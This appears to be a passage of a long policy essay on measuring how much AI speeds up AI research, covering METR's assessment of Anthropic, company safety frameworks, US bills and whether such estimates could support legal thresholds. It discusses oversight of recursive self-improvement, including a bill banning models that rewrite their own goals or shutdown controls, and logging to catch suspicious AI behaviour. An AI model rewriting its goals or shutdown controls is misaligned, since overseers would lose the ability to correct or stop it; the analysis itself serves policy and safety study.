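The unreleased models are evidence that Mythos Preview was not just a one-off jump. Mowshowitz thought the public models alone could support that reading, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. Including the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in Anthropic's system card for a recent Haiku model, to METR's 1.9.

They do not rule out a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. dprkay redrew METR's graph with different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos Preview fits the data quite well if the slope also rises to 1.63 times its earlier value. If so, some of the year's progress came from a larger model and will not recur, and next year's pace should be closer to 1.6 times the old one than to 1.9. The fit is informal and uses few models, but it shows how much the answer depends on the shape of the trend line an analyst chooses.

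### Choosing the earlier period

An unusually slow earlier period makes later progress look like a larger acceleration. METR acknowledges that Anthropic may have had such a period before late 2025. The company's pace of 29 points a year is 1.9 times its earlier pace of 15 points, but if its normal pace would have been 18 points, it is progressing only 1.6 times as fast as normal.

The earlier period may also include an acceleration. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, or about tenfold growth a year. Epoch AI found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in several of the four measures of AI capability it examined, but warned that progress on tasks whose answers are harder to check might not have sped up as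 much. By these measures, the industry had roughly doubled its pace before Anthropic's acceleration began.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a LessWrong thread opened in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist uses this history to explain METR's result differently. The 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's, and its models took over the frontier, so the industry's trend became almost the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic's models accelerated in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. This second break is visible in Epoch AI's public index, even with no internal models included. If both companies sped up once, by similar amounts, Anthropic may simply have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, which were not good enough in 2024 to explain it.

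Nostalgebraist estimates that Anthropic's pace before 2024 was a little higher than OpenAI's, so suppose that OpenAI's was 1 and Anthropic's was 1.1. After each doubles once, OpenAI's is 2 and Anthropic's is 2.2. Anthropic is now twice as fast as before, but only 1.1 times as fast as OpenAI was in 2025. A regulator who compared each company with its own past would find that its pace had doubled, but one who compared the industry's best models over the same years would find almost no change in pace.

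Averages across companies can instead overstate acceleration. Todd looked at revenue as a possible sign of acceleration and found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's from Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Combined growth sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even though neither company was growing faster than before.

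Using a company's own history avoids this problem but not nostalgebraist's. The evaluator could try to fix that one by starting the earlier period after the company adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. But the company's researchers were already using coding agents by then, so the earlier period would include some of the effect the evaluator wants to measure.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

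METR estimates that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It calls the figure substantially uncertain, and Brinsa describes it as a subjective estimate. If the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would then make progress 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. The table repeats this calculation for other paces, and for the case where AI accounts for only half of the increase.

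| Present pace relative to the earlier period | Speedup from AI if it causes 80% of the increase | If it causes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

At METR's central estimates, the company is progressing twice as fast as before, but less than twice as fast as it would today without AI. AI's effect could be larger than the table shows for two reasons. If AI already made progress 1.1 times as fast during the earlier period, its present effect is 1.1 times the figure in the table, because removing AI would also remove that earlier help. Progress without AI might also have slowed to 0.9 times the old pace by now, as ideas get harder to find. AI would then be responsible for more than the whole acceleration, and the speedup from it would be 2.2.

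The usual way to attribute an acceleration is to eliminate the other possible causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not produce this one, but that does not rule out extra compute for experiments, which can also speed up research, as Tadepalli argued. METR also did not verify how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety work. It had planned to, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. If Anthropic had moved compute from safety research to capabilities, models could have improved faster without any more help from AI.

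Hiring is harder to dismiss, since one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. But under Greenblatt's rule, with experiment compute on its old trend, doubling overall progress takes a serial uplift of 5.3. If ten times as many researchers make 5.6 times the progress, a company would need about nine times as many researchers as it would have had at its old growth rate to double its pace through hiring alone. Cotra assumes that Anthropic's workforce has kept growing at roughly its old rate. Hiring could still explain a modest part of the acceleration, especially if the new staff were unusually good.

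METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation could still be right about the start of the acceleration. METR thought AI had become the main cause by October 2026. The two views are compatible if the gains from reinforcement learning faded while AI's help grew. However, the index would look the same whether AI had replaced reinforcement learning as the main cause or reinforcement learning had driven the faster pace throughout, so evidence for a change of cause has to come from inside the company.

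Some of that evidence comes from interviews. One researcher said that staff had once skipped some experiments because coding a single idea could take up to two days, and that with AI they now tested far more ideas. This is one way AI could speed up progress, but it doesn't show how many of the extra ideas worked. The uplift of about 12 that staff reported came from informal emoji polls on Slack, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Staff disagreed about how much of the company's acceleration came from AI, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stresses that METR cited no decisive evidence on the cause.

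METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life". This is consistent with the 80% estimate, because AI can speed up research a great deal while people still direct it.

Evaluators could use at least two stronger methods. They could test whether progress speeds up after staff get access to a much better model. The dates METR collected would help, but dprkay expects a reasonably long delay before a new model's help appears in its successors, so the test needs several generations of models. Evaluators could also compare stages of the research process. If AI caused the acceleration, stages where researchers use it heavily should have sped up more than those where they hardly use it. METR saw data on separate parts of training, but its public assessment includes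 no figures for acceleration or AI's share at each stage.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and said it did so to protect details that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose when a redaction mattered to its conclusions. It lists evidence that it saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. Publishing everything might therefore have explained the disagreement to readers without resolving it.

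Readers can check the public part of the benchmark analysis. METR published a graph of AECI scores that includes unreleased models, which let dprkay test other trend lines, and Epoch AI's index provides an outside measure of the released models. But the AECI scores come from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company can repeat the tests on its private models. The 80% estimate is much harder to check because, as Cotra points out, METR's reasons for it are redacted. METR concedes that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also discloses that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

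Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but thought the size of the effect was hard to determine. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

### The estimate in the August risk report

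The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described the speedup from AI as significant but below a factor of 2, without disclosing how close to 2 the estimate was. METR compared it with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

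METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold, and a reader of the public version could reasonably have taken "less than two" to mean 1.3. I see no evidence in METR's later analysis that anyone can distinguish 1.97 from 2, since even the narrowest interval for the AECI runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

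In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models were low as of 15 July, but thought the models had plausibly crossed their early-warning threshold by then. The review came out in November, almost four months later.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. That claim compares actual progress with a counterfactual, whereas the slope of the AECI compares progress in two periods. Under METR's central estimates for October, progress was twice as fast as before but 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. A company could therefore consistently report that its progress had doubled in speed and deny that AI had doubled it. Readers need to know which comparison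 a company is making and how it arrived at the number.

### Google DeepMind's different finding

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate, and that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and greater investment by the organisation, not to AI's help with research.

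Kavukcuoglu's remarks in an interview the *Financial Times* published on 29 November seem hard to reconcile with that report. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports him as saying that AI now helped researchers with design, debugging, tuning models' settings and generating training data, and that it had contributed to both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. He did not claim that the process ran without people.

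The laboratory's pace may have changed in those weeks. Argon was the first of four Gemini 4 models that Google released between 13 October and 18 November, so the October analysis could not include the whole series. One model above the trend is also not enough to distinguish a jump from a faster trend, as the argument over Mythos Preview showed. But the four models offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they were not four successive improvements, and a company can release variants more often without improving its best model any faster.

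Both statements could also be true of the same period. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI might do a large part of the work and only keep progress at its old rate. AI would then be a major factor in every new model, but the index would rise as steadily as before, and comparing slopes would not reveal AI's contribution. To measure that contribution, Google DeepMind would have to estimate how far its pace would have fallen without AI, which it cannot do from its index alone.

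## Thresholds that companies and legislators have written

A company does not meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research if AI does much of its research but progress continues at its old pace. Anthropic reworded its safety policy in July 2026 to make this clear. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and members of the US Congress have chosen other measures, such as how much help each researcher gets, the time between model generations and what the models can do.

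### Anthropic's two routes

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, includes a threshold for automated research that a company can reach in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost.

The other route is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, capabilities improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or generally higher productivity. Finally, continuing the trend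 must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold. According to the policy, this differs from doubling researchers' productivity. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, so research has to go three times as fast. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, that requires a serial uplift of about 7.

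In the first condition, "the rate we'd expect" could mean today's pace without AI or a projection of the old trend. METR's central estimates for October imply that Anthropic was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, and twice as fast as its old pace. By these estimates, Anthropic had not met the condition on the first reading. That reading already requires AI to have doubled the pace, so asking whether AI plausibly caused the doubling adds nothing. On the second reading, Anthropic was at the threshold, and whether AI caused the doubling matters a great deal.

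Anthropic had already revised the threshold in April, and its July revision addressed the case in which progress stays steady. Ideas might become so much harder to find that progress without AI would fall to 0.4 times its old pace, while AI keeps it at the old pace. AI would then make progress 2.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, because the steady trend might continue. The threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In the policy, Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter obligations, might be sensible.

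Meeting the threshold does not by itself stop development. Anthropic plans ambitious security projects and systematic tests of its models' alignment. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It commits to delaying development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. In other circumstances, it would "strongly consider" pausing.

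Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and that decision also affects outside review. If a risk report covers a model that has crossed, and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk, Anthropic must give an almost unredacted version to an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company. It asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days.

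### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

The declaration appeared in the documents Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator in preparation for selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the passage. The original filing, on 26 October, warned investors that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November the company added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

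Anthropic filed the second amendment, *S-1/A-2*, on 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration. Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on its general pace of progress and on the models it expected to build, not on the performance of its existing ones. It also removed a sentence saying that the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

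A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected progress. But the policy requires outside review of reports on models that cross the threshold, and a forecast about the company's pace does not identify such a model.

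Companies have good reason to act on expectations, because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. A company that waits for benchmarks will tighten its precautions late. Even in November, METR could say only that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

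A forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a benchmark trend, though. Zinner points out that the filing does not name the future models behind the forecast or give a date or size for the acceleration expected from them. Anthropic is still evaluating the implications of its decision and has promised further reports.

### OpenAI's assistants and model generations

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The 2025 version sets two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI then has to tighten its security.

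This is a threshold in human-researcher equivalents. If an engineer is worth as much as a researcher, one assistant per researcher gives a parallel uplift of 2. That corresponds to a serial uplift of about 1.7 if λ, the measure of how well researchers' efforts add up, is 3/4, and 1.4 if it is 1/2. The median OpenAI researcher said in the autumn that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep its agents. If 60 people with agents are as good as 100 without, the parallel uplift is about 1.7. This is close enough to 2 that whether it meets the threshold depends on how much an engineer is worth compared with a researcher, which the definition doesn't specify.

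A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it is a superhuman AI research scientist. It also reaches that level if it causes a "generational" improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. At this level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

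A fivefold acceleration is much more than two and a half times as demanding as Anthropic's doubling. In the same example, where compute and algorithms each improve threefold a year, research would have to go nine times as fast if compute grew no faster than before. Greenblatt's rule then gives a serial uplift of about 54, compared with about 7 for a doubling.

The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical level is too permissive and that nobody can measure it. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, say how to compare releases, or specify how many months "several" means. This objection is serious because companies choose what to call a new generation. If a company released smaller improvements more often, its generations would get shorter without faster progress.

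The post proposes halting development when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon has passed two months. Two working months are about 330 hours, nearly four times the 87 hours that one extrapolation gave for Mythos Preview in April. This rule would be clearer, but it would limit a model's capabilities regardless of its effect on the speed of research. Evaluators would also need tasks that take people months to complete.

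OpenAI may soon replace these definitions. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, apparently still under the 2025 version of the framework. It also described stronger safeguards for releasing Astra, so a Critical rating does not necessarily prevent a model's release.

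### Google DeepMind's two levels

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a roughly comparable cost.

The automation level resembles Anthropic's first route, but that route requires replacing the whole research staff. The acceleration level depends on what has already happened, so Google DeepMind could not declare it met based on a forecast, as Anthropic did. The steady progress the laboratory reported in October would also keep it below this level, even if AI was doing a large part of the work.

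### A limit on the models themselves

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on *pretraining loss* and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they have become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Researchers often express it as perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely words.

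In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but wrote that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Using loss avoids having to estimate what would have happened without AI, but loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. If nostalgebraist is right that reinforcement learning caused the recent accelerations at OpenAI and Anthropic, a limit on loss alone could have missed both.

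### The bills in Congress

Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in August 2026. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, would monitor how well AI systems research and develop later models on their own, and would test this ability before models are released, according to Whitesides's office in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

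The bill comes closest of the three to naming a measurable quantity. Federal evaluators could ask developers for their internal metrics on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review, and for the methods behind them. Those estimates are output shares and have the weaknesses of any such count, although knowing the methods would help evaluators judge them. The share would also rise if a company stopped reviewing AI's work, which might matter for safety but would not show that research had become faster. The sponsors' description of the bill gives no level at which a developer would have to act.

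Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would go much further. According to a summary reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the bill would prohibit recursively self-improving models, as well as any model that rewrites its own basic goals or the controls for shutting it down. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would license model training, and independent auditors inside each frontier laboratory would report to it. On 29 September, Khanna was still planning to introduce the bill.

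The scope of the ban depends on how recursive self-improvement is measured, and the summary gives no measure. If the term covers any model that helps build its successor, the leading companies' current models qualify. If it means a model that improves itself without people, METR's finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training entirely on its own suggests that Anthropic's models do not.

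Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It has not become law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' summary does not mention self-improvement or the speed of research. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had rules in place, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. The magazine *Reason* reported in November that the ban also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits, and that Casar wanted a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement in the next Congress.

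None of the three bills, as their sponsors describe them, sets a number for AI's contribution to research. Two prominent laws set numerical thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. Neither threshold depends on whether people or AI did the research.

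| Text | Quantity | Number | Who measures | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement route | Research staff that models could replace | All, within five times the cost | Anthropic | Security, logging and reviewed risk reports; no automatic pause |
| Anthropic, acceleration route | Acceleration of progress, plausibly due to AI | 2 | Anthropic | The same |
| OpenAI, High | Help per researcher | One mid-career engineer each | OpenAI | Tighter security |
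| OpenAI, Critical | Time per model generation, or a superhuman AI researcher | One-fifth of the 2024 time | OpenAI | Halt until it specifies safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Progress compared with historical rates | "Substantially" faster | Google DeepMind | Tighter security |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Work of a research team that AI can do | All, at comparable cost | Google DeepMind | Tighter security |
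| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Developers' metrics, including work without human review | None | Developers and CAISI | Federal monitoring |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Whether a model recursively self-improves | None | New agency and auditors | Ban until approval |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Breadth and level of AI's abilities | None | New agency | Ban, with criminal penalties |

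## Whether the estimates are good enough for a legal threshold

Suppose a law required any company whose acceleration of progress was above 2 to stop developing more capable models until an agency approved. METR could tell its readers that Anthropic's figure was about 2 and that 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising, but the agency would have to decide whether each company was above the limit, and a company that disagreed could go to court.

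### What a limit requires of a quantity

A legal limit works well only if the quantity has a fixed definition, so that it means the same thing at every company and in every year. Different assessors with the same evidence should get similar numbers, and their error should be small compared with the distance between those numbers and the limit. A company should not be able to change its number easily without changing what the law is meant to limit. The agency also needs the number while it can still act on it. A road speed limit meets all these requirements. Speed has one definition, any working radar gun gives nearly the same reading, and police can stop the car within minutes.

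A number in a rule does not by itself define the quantity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that an earlier Anthropic threshold described a "dramatic acceleration" quite precisely in numbers, but that the company did not say how it would measure one.

Assessors can also disagree about a rule they have all read. On 6 November 2026, Cotra concluded from METR's public report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic did not declare the threshold met until four days later, and it based that declaration on a forecast rather than on any current model. Part of the disagreement was over whether the rule applied to a model, a company or a forecast. A statute could specify which of these it covers, but assessors could still disagree about how fast the company was moving.

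### How the four measures compare

AI's share of the critical path has no fixed definition, because a law could reasonably use either the path a project followed or the one it would have followed without AI. Two assessors relying on researchers' memories could also draw different graphs of the same project, and neither could finish until the project had ended.

Researcher equivalents are clearly defined, but the definition depends on a choice that no company will ever face, so analysts have to infer what a company would choose. The simplest version of Kwa's model produced estimates of Anthropic's uplift from 1.4 to 4.0, a range too wide to show whether Anthropic was above or below a limit of 2.

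A randomised trial of time saved measures something clearly defined, and statisticians can calculate its error, but the people AI helps most refuse to work without it. Surveys are quick and can cover thousands of staff, but the answers depend heavily on whether people think of last year's tasks or this year's. Under a legal limit, staff would also know that high answers could stop their own work.

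Company-level acceleration comes closest to meeting the requirements. A law could define it as the slope of a named index in one period divided by the slope in another. METR produced such an estimate, with an uncertainty interval, after eleven weeks at Anthropic. If the law limited the total pace regardless of cause, nobody would have to estimate what would have happened without AI.

Such a law would also apply to accelerations that have little to do with AI's research work, such as the one at OpenAI in 2024. Whether this is a fault depends on the law's purpose. The cause of the acceleration hardly matters if legislators fear that dangerous capabilities will arrive before safety work is ready, but if they fear that people are losing control of the research, the law would wrongly cover a company that went faster because it bought more processors.

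### An estimate of 1.9 and a limit of 2

METR's main benchmark analysis gave an acceleration of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. To find the chance that the true value is above 2, we can treat the estimate as lognormal, which means that it is equally likely to be too high or too low by any given factor. The spread, σ, comes from the width of the interval:

σ = ln(2.8/1.5)/(2 × 1.96) = 0.16

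The chance that the true value is above 2 is then

1 − Φ(ln(2/1.9)/σ) = 1 − Φ(0.32) = 37%

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the agency halted the company, it would have a 63% chance of being wrong. If it did nothing, it would have a 37% chance of being wrong.

Even the 37% depends on centring the curve on 1.9, although the interval stretches further above 1.9 than below it. Centring the curve on the middle of the interval, 2.05, gives a 56% chance of being above the limit. Civil courts in the United States usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, so the company would win at 37% and lose at 56%.

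The interval also does not account for the choice of scale and models. The last column of the table treats METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 as an 80% interval. This is an assumption, because METR did not attach a probability to the range.

| Estimated acceleration | Chance the true value is above 2, using the benchmark interval | Chance using the wider range |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Under 0.1% | 6% |
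| 1.5 | 4% | 19% |
| 1.9 | 37% | 44% |
| 2.6 | 95% | 79% |
| 3.4 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

With the benchmark interval, an agency could be 95% confident of its answer only if the estimate was below about 1.5 or above 2.6. With the wider range, it would need an estimate below 1.2 or above 3.4. More test scores would hardly change the last column, since they would not settle the choice of scale.

Whether the law limits total acceleration or the speedup from AI can matter even more than the error in the estimates. At METR's central estimates, a total acceleration of 2 corresponds to a speedup from AI of only about 1.7, and total acceleration would have to be 2.7 for the speedup from AI to reach 2. According to the benchmark interval, the company has a 37% chance of exceeding a limit of 2 on total acceleration, but only about a 2% chance of exceeding the same limit on the speedup from AI.

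The second figure treats the 80% as exact, although METR called it substantially uncertain. If AI caused only half of the increase, the speedup from AI could never reach 2, however fast the company went, because half of every gain would have happened without AI. Whether a company exceeded a limit on AI's own contribution would then depend almost entirely on the least certain number in the calculation.

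### How a developer could change its number

A developer could stay below a limit through defensible choices, without falsifying anything. The table shows the effect of such choices, using examples from earlier sections. The last row is a new calculation.

| Measure | What the developer changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the critical path | Reports the path the project followed, not the one it would have followed without AI | 29% | 7% |
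| Researcher equivalents | Assumes larger coordination losses among its agents | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Time saved | Asks about tasks from before AI, not last week's tasks | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Acceleration of progress | Argues that its normal pace was 18 points a year, not 15 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Acceleration of progress | Gives its newest model to most staff two months later | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The method in the last row works because METR dated each model from when most of Anthropic's employees could use it. If a company gains 29 points in 12 months but restricts the last model to a small team for another two months, the gain appears to have taken 14 months. The company would lose some of the model's help during the delay, but less if the small team included the researchers who needed it most.

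A company could also lower the figure by no longer preparing its models for the kinds of questions in the benchmark index. Their scores would then rise more slowly than their ability to do research. To counter this, an agency could choose its own tests and keep them secret, but it would need access to unreleased models, which METR did not have.

Redaction leaves the estimate unchanged, but it stops outsiders from noticing if something else has distorted it. A law could let an agency read everything that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment and keep it confidential, as drug regulators already do with trade secrets in applications for new medicines. That would protect the company, but other experts still could not check the agency's work.

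A limit would also reverse some present incentives. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses METR's estimate alongside Anthropic's plan to list its shares less than two weeks later, at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors may welcome evidence that a company's AI is speeding up its research. If a high estimate could halt the company's work, its executives would have reason to prefer a lower one. The data that companies publish voluntarily today are therefore a poor guide to what they would report under a limit.

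### What training-compute limits get right

The European Union and California avoided most of these difficulties by basing their thresholds on training compute. A common rule of thumb is that the number of operations equals six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below California's. The developer knows this before training starts, and two accountants with the same records would get nearly the same answer.

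The weakness of training compute as a legal threshold is that it is only loosely related to risk. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 10²⁵ in two years. At tenfold a year, the best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, the same drop would take one year. A limit fixed at 10²⁶ would then miss a model that reached the capability with 10²⁵ operations.

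Legislators have accepted compute thresholds that track danger only loosely because crossing one has modest consequences. California's law mainly requires developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. Developers can try to rebut the European presumption of systemic risk, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The threshold determines which developers regulators look at first, so an error in either direction is fairly easy to correct. A compute limit that banned models outright would need to track danger much more closely.

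### Counterfactuals in damages and carbon credits

Courts sometimes rely on estimates of what would have happened otherwise. In Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures (1946), the owners of a Chicago cinema had shown that film distributors conspired to keep new films from it. The owners estimated their losses by comparing the cinema's takings with those of a rival that got the films earlier, and with the cinema's own takings in previous years. The US Supreme Court accepted these estimates and held that wrongdoers should bear the risk of the uncertainty they create.

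Both comparisons have equivalents in AI research, where an evaluator can compare a company with its own past or with other companies. But a court awards damages only after finding that the defendant broke the law, whereas under a limit on acceleration, the estimate would itself determine whether the company had broken the law. US courts tolerate uncertainty about the size of a loss much more readily than uncertainty about whether the defendant caused one. An agency trying to prevent a catastrophe also lacks the advantages a court has when it awards damages. The court acts after the harm, with years of evidence and an expert on each side, and a mistake can be corrected on appeal by changing a sum of money.

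Carbon credits are a closer comparison, and a discouraging one. A forest project earns credits for the difference between the deforestation forecast without it and the deforestation that occurs. Suppose its developer forecasts a loss of 1,000 hectares without the project, and 400 hectares are lost. The developer can sell credits for 600 hectares. If only 500 hectares would have been lost without the project, it saved 100, and five-sixths of the credits represent no avoided deforestation.

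In a 2023 article in *Science*, Thales West and colleagues tested such forecasts by comparing 26 forest projects with similar areas that had no project. Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the others had reduced it by much less than they claimed. A forest developer gains by forecasting heavy deforestation without the project, whereas an AI company near a legal threshold would gain by forecasting fast progress without AI. If the company's rate of progress has doubled, and it argues that the rate would have risen 1.5-fold without AI, the estimated speedup from AI falls from 2-fold to about 1.3-fold.

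West and colleagues could find the error because comparable forests existed. No frontier AI company works without AI, so nobody can make the same comparison for AI research. A legislature could at least write the old pace into the law as a number, so that companies couldn't choose the earlier period afterwards. If the old pace was 15 points a year on a stated index, a limit of twice that pace would be 30 points a year. The agency would then have to keep the index comparable as models became too capable for the old tests, and the companies would lobby over how it did so.

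### Telling self-improvement from routine development

Even a perfect measurement would not show where the limit should be. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) raises this objection to all the metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed, because nobody knows what value indicates excessive risk. The objection applies equally to a limit of 2, since nothing in the evidence suggests that danger begins there rather than at 1.5 or 3.

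Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a similar concern among the 25 researchers in the field they interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers disagreed about whether red lines would work, and many saw a trade-off in how to specify them. A benchmark score is easy to check but may have little to do with the danger, while "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to measure. One former researcher at a frontier company still saw merit in a rigid rule, calling it "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

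One alternative is to regulate how a company arranges its research instead of how fast it goes. In November, Lorica asked what should count as AI-driven self-improvement and what meaningful independent evaluation would require. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is working on both questions. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* also aims to develop ways to monitor self-improving systems and escalate concerns about them. It finds broad agreement that these systems need a new kind of oversight, but not on what kind.

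A Chinese proposal is more detailed. An article on the business site Huxiu, 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), divides AI's role in research into five tiers.

| Tier | What AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary help with research | No extra limits |
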